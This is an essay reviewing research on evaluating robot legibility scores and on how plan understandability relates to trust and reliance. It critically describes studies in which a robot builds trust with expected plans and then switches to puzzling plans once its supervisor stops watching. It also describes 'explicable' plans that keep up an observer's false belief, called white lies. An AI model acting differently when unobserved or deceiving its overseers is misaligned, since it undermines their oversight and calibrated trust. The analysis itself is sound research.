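Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026), in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, tested whether people could identify the meaning of a mobile robot's signals and had them separately rate how difficult the signals were to understand. The robot signalled either with coloured lights or through a small humanoid on top that could speak and gesture. The signals meant that the robot was operating normally, was trying to get attention, was about to turn, had an error or was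 blocked. People chose each signal's meaning from a list. The analysis covered 97 people who watched videos online and 139 who saw the robot in a museum.

| | Online | Museum |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65% | 35% |
| Ease score (higher means easier) | 3.33 | 2.95 |

The share of correct answers fell by nearly half, but ease ratings declined only modestly, so collecting the ratings alone would have understated the loss of accuracy. The setting accounted for 39% of the variation in correct answers that the type of signal did not explain, but only 5% of the corresponding variation in ease ratings. The type of signal mattered more for ease than for correct answers, so a design change could make a robot feel much easier to understand while improving people's accuracy less.

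The museum itself may not account for the whole drop. Online viewers could replay the videos, while museum visitors watched in groups of 5 to 30 and saw each signal live. Schreiter and colleagues also don't report whether the people who found a signal easy were the ones who understood it.

Baer and colleagues compared people's self-ratings with the accuracy of their predictions. Averaged over the four groups, none of the five self-ratings had a correlation above 0.24 with accuracy. In the group with the least accurate overlays, 37% agreed that they understood how the program worked, but the group's predictions were right only 52.5% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Self-ratings were most informative when the overlays were completely correct, which is when people least needed a warning.

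### When a different task reverses the result

Even a question with a right answer can mislead if it makes people attend to something they would normally ignore. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of food with explanations from a simulated AI program. Some explanations showed four similar plates, and others listed the ingredients the program had recognised.

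In the first experiment, 183 people predicted whether the program would say that a plate's fat content was above a certain level. In the second, 102 people decided for themselves whether the fat content was above that level, and they could see the program's recommendation. Of these, 65 also saw explanations, and the rest were in comparison groups without them.

| | Predicting the program's decision | Making the decision |
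|---|---|---|
| Trust with similar plates, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.44 |
| Trust with ingredient lists, out of 5 | 3.40 | 3.68 |
| Preferred by most people | similar plates (62%) | ingredient lists (63%) |
| Accuracy with similar plates when the program was wrong | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy with ingredient lists when the program was wrong | 41% | 48% |

The prediction task wrongly indicated which explanation people would prefer when they had a decision to make. The ratings within the decision task were misleading too. People trusted the ingredient lists more and reported understanding both kinds of explanation about equally well, but they overruled the program's bad advice more often when they saw similar plates.

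Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and obtained the same main results. But the differences in trust were small, and the "actual" decision was still an online quiz about food that participants did not eat. The experiments show that a simplified task can reverse a preference, but they do not measure how often this happens.

The researchers think attention explains the reversal. People have to study the program's explanation to predict its decision, but they can make their own decision without reading it. When 11 other people made the decisions while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction task. Having to talk may have made them study the explanations more closely.

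The usual tests require participants to pay close attention to the robot. In the block-tower experiment, the 13 people who labelled every action had no other work to do. Factory workers have their own jobs to do, so at least one test should give participants a separate task and question them about the robot only occasionally.

### From no people to real work

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels of evaluation. A functionally grounded evaluation uses a formal definition instead of people. A human-grounded evaluation gives people a simplified task. An application-grounded evaluation tests people on the real task, or something close to it. For a warehouse robot, these could mean calculating a legibility score, asking online viewers to guess the robot's destination, and studying the people who pick orders beside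 it.

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider the first level most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the measure. They also allow it for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical. Their general rule is that a claim should match its evaluation. If a new planner raises a calculated score, its designers can claim a higher score, but they need people to support a claim about understanding. Buçinca and colleagues' results show that moving from a simplified task to a real one also needs checking. (Their "proxy task" involves people, whereas Doshi-Velez and Kim use the term for evaluations without any.)

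Baer and colleagues tested the step from a calculated measure to people. They controlled how much of each overlay covered the relevant part of the curve:

| Share of the overlay in the right place | People's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

More accurate overlays helped, but the benefit was uneven. The researchers could rule out a drop of 10 percentage points between the last two groups, but both were close to guessing, so scores had little room to fall further. The difference between the first two groups was inconclusive, with a 95% interval from a 14.8-point drop to a 1.7-point gain. A designer who raised the calculated measure from 85% to 100% therefore would not know whether this made a difference to people.

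*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) uses simulated users to predict which explanations will suit which tasks, then tests the predictions on people. This is a sensible way to decide which experiments to run. But the paper's general hypothesis is that people will either agree with the simulated users or show no distinguishable difference, and a small study could easily support that.

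### When no single question is good enough

The criterion itself can be wrong. In Schreiter and colleagues' study, a humanoid on a robot said that the way was blocked and asked people to clear it, but none of the answers people could choose from was about an obstacle. The researchers counted "an error occurred" as the correct interpretation, and 54% chose it. A person who chose "tried to get attention" may have fully understood the request.

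Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained how to validate a test of an attribute such as anxiety, which no single criterion captures fully. They called such an attribute a construct. To establish construct validity, a researcher predicts what else should be true if the test measures the construct, then checks those predictions.

In their example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. A correlation of 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense the students seem would support the anxiety interpretation. If the test is unrelated to the students' career aims and social class, ambition becomes a less likely explanation.

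If a score measures how well observers understand a robot's plan, they should guess the goals of high-scoring plans correctly more often and coordinate with the robot sooner. Telling observers which blocks are heavy should help them understand plans that avoid heavy blocks, and it should raise the scores of those plans if the score takes account of what observers know. Painting the robot a different colour should change neither the observers' understanding nor the score. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the score, in the measure it is compared with or in the theory that connects them, so researchers need to test several predictions to find out which.

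Campbell and Fiske (1959) made part of this approach more systematic in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same thing. Discriminant evidence shows that a measure is not too closely related to measures of other things. Researchers need both because answers collected in the same way tend to agree whatever the questions are about.

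In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty had a correlation of 0.74. The courtesy ratings had a correlation of only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings apparently reflected a general opinion of each child more than the particular trait.

Two invented scores for robot plans show how the same check would work:

| Correlation with | Score A | Score B |
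|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses of the goal | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Ratings of how understandable the plan is | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Ratings of how much people like the plan | 0.1 | 0.6 |

A researcher who collected only ratings of understanding would choose score B. The other two rows suggest that score B mainly predicts approval, while score A better measures whether people know the goal. Most studies of explicability can't make this distinction because they don't include both a measure of liking and a test with right answers.

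### Which plans and which people

If all the test plans come from a planner that uses the score, they will cover only a narrow range of scores and leave out whatever the planner avoids. It is better to draw problems at random from the intended setting and produce plans by several methods, including asking people to suggest them. Wallkotter and colleagues published the data on their handmade reaches so that others could test new scores without recruiting participants. The data become less useful for this as designers adjust their scores to fit the published reaches, because the scores are then no longer being tested on unseen examples.

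Calibration and testing need different plans and different people. Suppose 20 people each judge 40 plans, giving 800 answers. A researcher could calibrate the score on 450 answers, from 15 people judging 30 plans, and test it on 50 answers, from the other five people judging the other ten plans. The remaining 300 answers don't provide a clean test because each shares either its person or its plan with the calibration set, but they can help show whether a failure comes from the plans or from the people. Near-copies, such as the same plan with the block names swapped, have to be kept together in either the calibration set or the test set.

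The next comparison is with something simple. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.5 with people's correct guesses, plan length has one of −0.6 with the same guesses, and the score has one of −0.7 with plan length. The score's correlation with the guesses among plans of equal length, known as a partial correlation, is then

[0.5 − (−0.6 × −0.7)] ÷ √[(1 − 0.6²) × (1 − 0.7²)] = 0.08 ÷ 0.57 = 0.14

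The score looked useful mainly because short plans scored well and people found short plans clearer, so a designer could get most of the score's benefit by counting steps.

A score that passes can still depend on features of the original setting. The second setting should therefore change one or more of these features, such as the viewing angle, the building's layout or how long the observers have worked with the robot. The museum results show how much a change of setting can matter even when the signals stay the same.

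### How much a correlation of 0.5 establishes

The 640-person benchmark found correlations of around 0.5 between most legibility scores and people's guesses, over 32 clips. To see how precise such a figure is, a researcher can convert the correlation r to a scale on which its sampling error is roughly normal:

z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)]

For r = 0.5, z is 0.549. Its standard error is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of items, which here gives 1/√29, or 0.186. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.185 to 0.913, which converts back to a correlation between 0.18 and 0.72. Over that range, a score goes from nearly useless to quite good for comparing plans. The interval is slightly wider for the rank correlations in the benchmark.

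This calculation also assumes the 32 clips are independent, but they came from only eight reaches, each cut off at four points. If the overlap meant the clips held only as much information as 13 independent ones, the interval would run from −0.07 to 0.82. With only eight, it would run from −0.32 to 0.89.

Inconsistent human answers also lower the correlation, and Campbell and Fiske say that any such figure has to be judged in light of the two measures' reliabilities. If the average human answers have a reliability of 0.7, the estimated correlation with noise-free answers is

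0.5 ÷ √0.7 = 0.60

The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. The correction raises this share from 25% to 36%, so the score still leaves 64% of the variation between plans unexplained. The correction doesn't reduce the uncertainty. The corrected interval for 32 independent clips is 0.22 to 0.86.

Recruiting more people makes the answers for each plan more reliable, but it can't show how the score performs on plans that nobody tested. Suppose a researcher can afford 640 answers, a single answer has a reliability of 0.1, and the score's correlation with noise-free answers is 0.6. The average of k answers has a reliability of 0.1k ÷ [1 + 0.1(k − 1)]. The researcher could divide the answers in two ways:

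| | 8 plans, 80 answers each | 80 plans, 8 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the average answers | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Expected correlation | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| 95% interval | −0.23 to 0.91 | 0.21 to 0.58 |
| Interval after correcting for noise | −0.24 to 0.96 | 0.31 to 0.84 |

The first design gives the higher correlation, but only the second can rule out the possibility that the score is useless, even though its answers are much noisier. The first design's interval would still run from about −0.18 to 0.92 with an unlimited number of people, because the score might just happen to work well on those eight plans.

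Wallkotter and colleagues calculated that they needed 506 people and added 26% for likely dropouts. Cost and time limited the number of reaches. For comparing scores, the money would have been better spent on many more reaches with fewer people per reach.

### Plans chosen for their high scores

Testing a score on randomly sampled plans can make it look safer than it is. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 plans a robot could carry out have a feature that baffles people but produces the highest scores. A random sample of 32 plans has about a 72% chance of containing none of them, so the score could easily pass the test. But a planner that picks the highest-scoring of all 1,000 plans will always choose a baffling one.

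Standard legibility scores are wrong in this way when they favour a detour like the one that ruled out the mail. A better planner makes the problem worse because it is more likely to find such plans.

Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar problem with coaching. If coaching raises pupils' test scores and also improves their schoolwork, the test is a valid measure of intellectual ability, but if it raises only the scores, the test is a poor measure. A planner that searches for high scores is in effect coaching the plan, so researchers need to check whether people's understanding improves along with the score.

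A designer can test whether a planner selects plans that a proxy score overrates by varying how many candidates it compares. For each of a new set of problems, the planner could choose the highest-scoring of 10, 100 and 1,000 candidate plans. If people identify the robot's goal 70% of the time with 10 candidates, 80% with 100 and 65% with 1,000, the largest search has begun selecting plans that the score overrates. The designer can limit the search or correct the score. A corrected score needs another test on new plans, because it may overrate different plans.

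### When a robot could stop asking

A high correlation with human judgement does not justify no longer asking people, since they may still misunderstand the particular plans that the robot chooses. A more direct test compares three sets of plans for the same problems: those chosen using the score, those chosen by asking people, and those chosen by a simple rule such as taking the shortest. The score can replace the questions if people understand the plans chosen with it nearly as well as those chosen by asking, and clearly better than those chosen by the simple rule.

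The researcher has to define "nearly" in advance, as Baer and colleagues did when they set a limit of 10 percentage points, or two extra mistakes in 20. Suppose people correctly identify the robot's destination in 90% of the plans chosen by asking and 88% of those chosen by the score. With one answer per plan, about 83 plans in each group would be enough to rule out a true loss of 10 points at the usual 5% error rate. Ruling out a loss of 5 points would take almost 600 in each group.

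Such a result would justify using the score for the tested purpose, in similar settings, with similar observers and at the same strength of search. If the robot also uses the score to decide whether a plan is clear enough to carry out, researchers need to test that cut-off separately.

Some measures come to be trusted over the human judgements that first supported them. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer. People initially accepted it because it agreed roughly with their sense of hot and cold, but it proved more consistent than that sense and fitted into a successful theory of heat. People now trust a thermometer even when a room feels warmer than it indicates.

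A plan score could replace people's ratings in this way if it predicted their correct guesses and successful coordination better than the ratings did. It couldn't replace the guesses and coordination themselves. Unlike temperature, which exists whether or not anyone feels it, understandability depends on observers, so a plan that baffles everyone who sees it is not understandable, whatever its score.

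Researchers would need to ask observers again when the robot gains new abilities, moves to a different kind of workplace or meets people unlike those in the test, including people who know the robot much better or worse. They would also need to ask again when a new planner searches more widely or produces scores outside the tested range.

Some changes will go unnoticed, so it makes sense to keep asking people about a small random sample of plans. If they understand all of the first 30, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of misunderstood plans is still about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 plans, all of them understood.

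## Why an understandable plan is not evidence of trust

A score that passes these tests shows that people understand the plans it rates highly. A designer may also want to know whether people will trust the robot, and whether they should. These are separate questions, although papers often give trust as a reason for making plans comprehensible.

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on how people use automatic systems, defines trust as an attitude. Someone who trusts a robot expects it to help them achieve their goals when they are uncertain and have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as following the robot down a corridor or leaving its work unchecked. A person can have one without the other. A nurse may trust a delivery robot but carry the medicine herself because that takes less effort than setting the robot up. Another may distrust it and use it anyway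 because she has no time to walk.

Trustworthiness is a property of the robot, and Lee and See equate it with the robot's capability. Trust is calibrated when it matches that capability. If people trust a robot too much, they may rely on it when they shouldn't. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. If people trust a system too little, they may reject one that would have helped, as some paper mill operators did with automated controllers.

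A person's trust can also match a robot's average reliability but be wrong for each task. Suppose a robot delivers 95% of parcels safely but only 55% of hot drinks. Someone who expects it to succeed 75% of the time at both is right about the average if it carries equal numbers of each, but will check too many parcels and too few drinks.

### From a score to deserved trust

An argument from a high score to deserved trust has three steps, and each needs its own evidence:

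| Step | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The plan scores well, so people understand it | correct answers about the robot's goal or next action |
| People understand the plan, so they trust the robot | a measure of trust, compared between people who do and don't understand the plan, for robots that perform equally well |
| People trust the robot, so it deserves trust | the robot's record on the task, including its failures |

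Asking people how they feel can't establish the last step. The first two steps can each hold fairly well even if we can't infer much about trust from the score, just as two legibility scores can each agree fairly well with people's guesses but not with each other.

Lee and See describe three kinds of information that trust can rest on: how well a system performs, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. People tend to trust a system if they can understand how it works and it also seems capable of achieving their goals. An understandable plan helps people see how a robot works, but may reveal little about whether it can achieve their goals. Lee and See also argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand completely. A person may therefore trust a robot a great deal without fully understanding it.

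### Reasons to expect a connection

Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that explicable plans can help build trust, especially among observers who aren't experts. Persiani and Hellström write that differences between the robot's model and the observer's can make the robot's behaviour harder to interpret and eventually lead to a loss of trust. Neither paper measured trust, and Persiani and Hellström rely on earlier work for their claim.

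Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) describe a view in which trust depends first on an accurate mental model, which lets an operator understand and predict the system, and then on the system's ability to do its job. This supports a link between trust and *correct* understanding. Most explicability scores do not check whether an observer's understanding is correct.

The best-known experiment is in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015). Eighteen people filled tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and collect the matching ingredients. Each person worked with three versions of the robot, in a sequence that varied between participants. The test was the third of four orders, when two cups stood close together and the participant didn't know which one the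 robot would take.

| | Functional | Predictable | Legible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement of the arm | avoids collisions, but erratic | efficient reach | exaggerated to show which cup is the target |
| Time to identify the cup | longest | shorter | 33% shorter than predictable |
| Trust rating | lowest | higher | not significantly different from predictable |

The trust scale had three statements, including "The robot was trustworthy". Functional movement scored significantly lower on it than either alternative (p < 0.0001), which is evidence that movement people can't interpret lowers trust. The researchers deliberately made the contrast large by generating several functional movements and picking the least legible. Some participants thought the robot was searching for a cup or trying to trick them when it moved this way.

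Legible movement helped 17 of the 18 people identify the cup sooner than predictable movement did, and 12 people liked it best of the three. But its trust ratings were not significantly higher than those for predictable movement. With 18 people, the study could have missed a small increase, but a clear improvement in reading the robot's goal did not bring a clear improvement in trust. In her doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) summarises the results as showing that predictability and legibility increase ratings "such as trust or comfort". Both did increase trust ratings compared with functional movement, but the experiment didn't show that legible movement increases trust more than predictable movement does.

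The ratings may also reflect a general opinion of each version. Functional movement scored lowest on every scale, including comfort and capability. Participants' ratings of the robot's predictability and legibility had a correlation of 0.91, although the researchers had designed the movements to separate the two. Participants apparently decided that the movement they found easier to work with was also the one they would have expected.

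All three versions fetched the same cups in the same order and took the same time to reach for them. The robot was therefore equally reliable at fetching cups in each version, but people's trust in it changed. Some of that change was reasonable, since a robot that hides its target until the last moment is a worse partner in this task. However, people's trust ratings did not indicate whether the robot would bring the right cup.

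Participants' behaviour changed less than their ratings. Some leaned away from the erratic arm, but people generally kept working while it moved. Their main complaint was that it was hard to coordinate with. Dragan and colleagues suggest that the laboratory setting may have led participants to trust the robot's safety too much.

### Building trust and then spending it

Trust usually develops over many tasks. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021) models a supervisor who decides before each task whether to watch the robot. The robot can follow a plan the supervisor expects or a more efficient one that looks wrong. A supervisor who is watching may stop the robot if it follows the more efficient plan.

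The model has four levels of trust. A perfectly explicable plan always raises trust by one level, unless it is already at the top. For any other plan, if w is the probability that the supervisor watches and q is the probability that a watched plan leaves trust unchanged, then

- trust rises with probability 1 − w
- trust stays the same with probability w × q
- trust falls with probability w × (1 − q)

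The researchers tested a version in which q was 0 for the lower-cost plan. If the supervisor watches 70% of the time, that plan has a 70% chance of lowering trust and a 30% chance of raising it, because a supervisor who wasn't watching learns only that the robot succeeded. So trust in this model can grow without the supervisor understanding the plan at all.

The researchers calculated which kind of plan the robot should choose at each level of trust. In most versions of the model, it should use explicable plans at the two lower levels and more efficient but puzzling plans at the two higher ones, where the supervisor is unlikely to be watching and the robot has little reason to make its plan understandable. Someone who measured trust and explicability in such a team at one moment could therefore find that they were *negatively* related.

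Zahedi and colleagues then recruited 79 people, mostly graduate students, to supervise a simulated robot for ten rounds. In each round, a person could watch the robot or earn extra points by labelling images. They lost points if the robot failed while they weren't watching. After every round, they rated how predictable and dependable the robot was and how much faith and trust they had in it. The analysis left out people who watched three rounds or fewer.

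| Claim | In the model | In the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Explicable plans raise trust | always, up to the top level | average ratings rose over ten rounds |
| Puzzling plans lower trust | always, if watched | no significant change when every plan was puzzling |
| People who trust the robot watch it less | yes | estimated chance of watching fell from 72% at the lowest level to 23% at the highest |
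| The robot's own model is correct | yes | not tested |

By the last round, average trust on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.74 for the robot that adapted its plans to trust, 0.55 for one that chose between the two kinds of plan at random, and 0.39 for one that always took the more efficient plan. The result for puzzling plans doesn't disprove the model's rule, because the average includes rounds that people didn't watch. A direct test would compare each person's trust before and after they watched a plan.

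The experiment supports a connection between expected behaviour and trust, but it provides less evidence about understanding. Participants were told to expect the shortest route on their map. In three of the four tasks, the robot's more efficient plan was impossible on that map, so they were comparing a robot that seemed to work with one that seemed broken. One of the four items on the trust questionnaire was also predictability, and a robot that does what people expect will score higher on that item almost by definition. If that score rose by 0.4 and the other three stayed the same, the average would still rise by 0.1.

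The figures on watching are valuable because they connect what people said with what they did. But each level of trust was paired with a different task, so differences between the tasks could explain some of the decline.

Zahedi and colleagues allow the robot to seek complete trust because they assume that its model of the task is correct, so nothing terrible happens when nobody is watching. For a robot whose model may be wrong, they suggest adding a large penalty for failing unobserved, so that it doesn't build up trust it hasn't earned. The size of that penalty must be based on evidence about how often the robot fails, which an explicability score doesn't contain.

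### A plan can be explicable and deceptive

The Bayesian explicability score counts any explanation the observer already had in mind, whether or not it is true. In the same paper, Sreedharan and colleagues define a score for deception that rises as the observer's belief in the robot's true model falls:

deception is proportional to −P(true model | behaviour)

A probability can't be lower than 0, so deception is greatest when the observer gives the true model no chance at all.

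In the earlier example, a robot that has trouble moving has to darken a room. The householder has never considered that it might have this trouble, so they give the true model a probability of 0. They give a robot that moves easily a prior of 0.9, and "something I haven't thought of" a prior of 0.1. The robot struggles across to the light switch, at a cost of 11, when breaking a bulb would have cost 4. If this behaviour has a likelihood of 0.5 under the householder's model and 0.05 under the unknown one, explicability is 0.45/0.455, or 0.99. The plan therefore gets nearly the highest possible score for explicability, but it also gets the highest possible score for deception because the true model has a probability of 0.

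Sreedharan and colleagues compare such plans to white lies because they are meant to make the interaction easier, without malicious intent. This is a fair answer to an accusation of malice, but it doesn't help the householder judge the robot. Someone who has often seen the robot reach the switch might ask it to fetch urgent medicine from upstairs. They would be trusting an ability the robot doesn't have, partly because of the explicable plans.

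In their book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan and colleagues are more doubtful. They write that it isn't clear whether people want AI systems to tell white lies, and warn that trust can be "weaponized".

The 2020 paper also proposes a stricter rule, under which the robot considers only plans that are optimal in its own model and picks the one closest to what the observer expects. Sreedharan and colleagues describe this as lying only by omission. The robot couldn't make the suboptimal trip to the switch and would have to break a bulb. If breaking either of two bulbs were equally optimal, it could choose the less surprising one.

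The rule stops the robot from choosing a suboptimal plan to keep up a false impression, but it often leaves the robot few plans to choose from. If only one plan is optimal, the robot must follow it however odd it looks. The rule also doesn't guarantee that the observer learns the truth, because an optimal plan may happen to fit a false belief. Nor does it guarantee a good plan, since broken glass on the floor is dangerous even if the robot's model assigns no penalty to it.

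A robot could instead tell the householder that it has trouble moving. Zahedi and colleagues count a plan as perfectly explicable if the observer expected it from the start or if an explanation made it seem the best choice. Both have the same effect on trust in their model, and they leave the question of whether people see a difference to future work. The distinction is important for calibration because a true explanation corrects the observer's belief, while an expected plan leaves it unchanged.

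### Sensible-looking plans that are wrong

Whether a plan looks sensible and whether it is sound are separate matters, so all four combinations can occur:

| | Sound plan | Unsound plan |
|---|---|---|
| Looks sensible | a direct route along a clear corridor | a direct route through rubble that isn't on the observer's map |
| Looks puzzling | a sharp lane change by a car with better sensors than a human driver | a guide robot that goes in circles because it is lost |

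The lane-change example comes from Kulkarni and colleagues. The car's quick, calculated moves may be the best it can make, but a passenger may think the car is reckless because they imagine making the same moves with their own abilities. A slower lane change would reassure the passenger without improving the car's sensors or steering.

In one of Zahedi and colleagues' tasks, the supervisor's map gave the expected route a cost of 13 and the robot's preferred route a cost of 19. On the robot's map, the expected route had a cost of 500, because crossing or removing rubble had a high cost. Hanni and Zhang's taxi study found a similar conflict. The most explicable schedule had the worst payoff and left people with a false belief about the traffic. Researchers designed these settings to make the robot's and the observer's models disagree, so the examples don't show how often this happens. But explicable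 planning exists because the two models can disagree.

### Following a robot that has already failed

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) found in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* that people kept relying on a robot after watching it get lost, which suggests that reliance doesn't depend on sensible behaviour. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes the procedure. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", secretly controlled by a researcher, led each volunteer to a conference room. For some volunteers, it first entered the wrong room and circled twice. While the volunteer was reading with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot then pointed towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the volunteer had entered through.

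All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it perform badly. That group is small, but its result is still hard to reconcile with a large loss of reliance, because the 95% interval for the share who would follow such a robot runs from about 75% to 100%.

The researchers also tested other failures with 16 more people. In one version, an experimenter said that the robot had broken down. In another, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had entered. R&D World reported that, of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it and three used the marked exit. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, so 11 of the 16 in the other versions did too.

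The dark-room version is better evidence of overtrust than the main experiment. In the main experiment, the robot pointed to an exit, so following it wasn't obviously a mistake, whatever it had done earlier. In the dark-room version, people could see that something was wrong with the direction itself.

It is less certain that they trusted the robot. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations that the researchers considered. People may have realised they were in no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to finish the experiment. Georgia Tech's account adds that the robot may have become an authority figure under time pressure. It also reports that people in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes, so the same kind of failure can have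 different effects in different settings.

A later experiment suggests that the willingness to follow extends beyond one group of volunteers. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot Guided Evacuation* (2023), a smoke alarm surprised 112 people, alone or in groups. A robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit, and about 95% followed it.

These people had little difficulty understanding where the robot was directing them, since an arm pointing to an exit is about as legible as a robot's behaviour can be. But the clear gesture didn't show whether the exit was safe, and the robot's earlier, puzzling detour didn't stop anyone in the main experiment from following it.

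Explanations can strengthen this tendency. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2020), Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues simulated an emergency in which the robot pointed one way and the crowd went another. People were more likely to follow the robot when it explained itself. This helps when the robot knows that an exit is blocked, but it can put people in danger when the robot is mistaken.

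### Newer evidence on errors and transparency

Some errors do little damage to a robot's reputation because they don't look like errors. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed people videos of a robot picking up and placing objects. In some videos it lost its grip or froze, and in others it smoothly moved the wrong object or put an object in the wrong place. After each video, participants bet money either on the robot's next attempt or on a coin toss.

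Choosing the wrong object or place hurt the robot's perceived reliability less than dropping something or freezing, and people mistook some of these errors for successes. So a robot that smoothly does the wrong task can seem more reliable than one that fumbles the right task. Later successes restored people's confidence. Betting is a good measure because people lose money when they judge wrongly, but it is coarse. If both bets pay the same, it makes sense to bet on the robot whether its chance of success is 55% or 95%.

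More information about the robot does not always make people more careful. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a family healthcare robot contradicted what a person remembered. Participants tended to side with the robot, whether its transparency was low or high, and most often explained the disagreement by assuming that the person had forgotten or overlooked something. The paper calls this overtrust. That description is right only if the robot's record was less reliable than the person's memory, and participants' preference for the robot doesn't show whether it was.

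Other research builds the connection between legibility and trust into the measurement. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) estimates trust partly from the robot's movement, including its smoothness and the curvature of its path, and uses curvature as a measure of legibility. But a path has the same curvature whether or not the co-worker trusts the robot. Curvature isn't a dependable sign of legibility either, because Dragan and Srinivasa had found that very curved paths made people less confident about the robot's target. Researchers should check such an estimate against people's reliance on the robot before using it in place of a question about trust.

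Pagliarani and colleagues review evidence that trust also depends on drops in reliability, the size of errors and whether several errors occur close together, especially near the end of an interaction. Two robots with equally clear movements could therefore earn very different levels of trust. They recommend that a robot become more predictable as its uncertainty grows, and that it give way or ask for clarification when movement alone can't resolve an ambiguity. The robot's behavior would then reflect how much it knows, which an observer needs in order to calibrate their trust.

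### Measuring reliance when the robot is right and wrong

To find out whether trust is deserved, researchers need tasks in which the robot is right and tasks in which it is wrong, and they need to record what people do in both. Suppose a robot is right in 80 of 100 tasks, and a designer compares two ways of planning:

| Invented results | Puzzling plans | Familiar plans |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating, out of 5 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
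| Person relies on the robot when it is right (80 tasks) | 48 | 72 |
| Person relies on the robot when it is wrong (20 tasks) | 4 | 14 |
| Correct decisions about whether to rely on it | 64 | 78 |

The familiar plans get higher ratings and lead to more correct decisions. But compared with the puzzling plans, people ignored the robot in 24 fewer tasks where it was right and followed it in 10 more where it was wrong (14 instead of four). The puzzling plans are therefore the better choice if following a wrong robot does more than 2.4 times as much harm as ignoring a right one. In an evacuation, the ratio could be far higher.

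Several studies provide parts of such a test. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, recorded both whether people chose a robot guide in a virtual maze and how much they said they trusted it. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), participants decided before each delivery whether to let a robot carry medicine by itself or steer it by remote control. The robot succeeded 75% of the time on its own, so researchers could compare people's choices with its known capability. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), some participants both rated their trust in a plan and accepted or rejected it. A researcher who knows which plans are correct can use this method to separate good acceptances from bad ones.

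For robot plans, the test should also include wrong plans that look sensible and right plans that look odd, so that how understandable a plan is varies independently of whether it is right. Otherwise, people could do well by accepting whatever looks familiar, and the results would not show what happens when appearances mislead. Real failures may be too rare for this, since a robot that is wrong 5% of the time would make only one mistake in 20 tasks on average. Researchers can add failures in a simulation, but frequent failures will lower trust, so it may be better to show each person one failure and recruit more people.

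Legible movement might help people decide when to rely on a robot. *Legible Shared Autonomy* argues that people handed over control earlier because they could recognise that the robot had inferred the right object. Legible movement should also reveal a wrong inference sooner, so that people take back control earlier. Trials in which the robot confidently heads for the wrong object could test this, but the study had none. If legible movement made people hand over control sooner in those trials too, it would have increased their reliance without improving their judgement.
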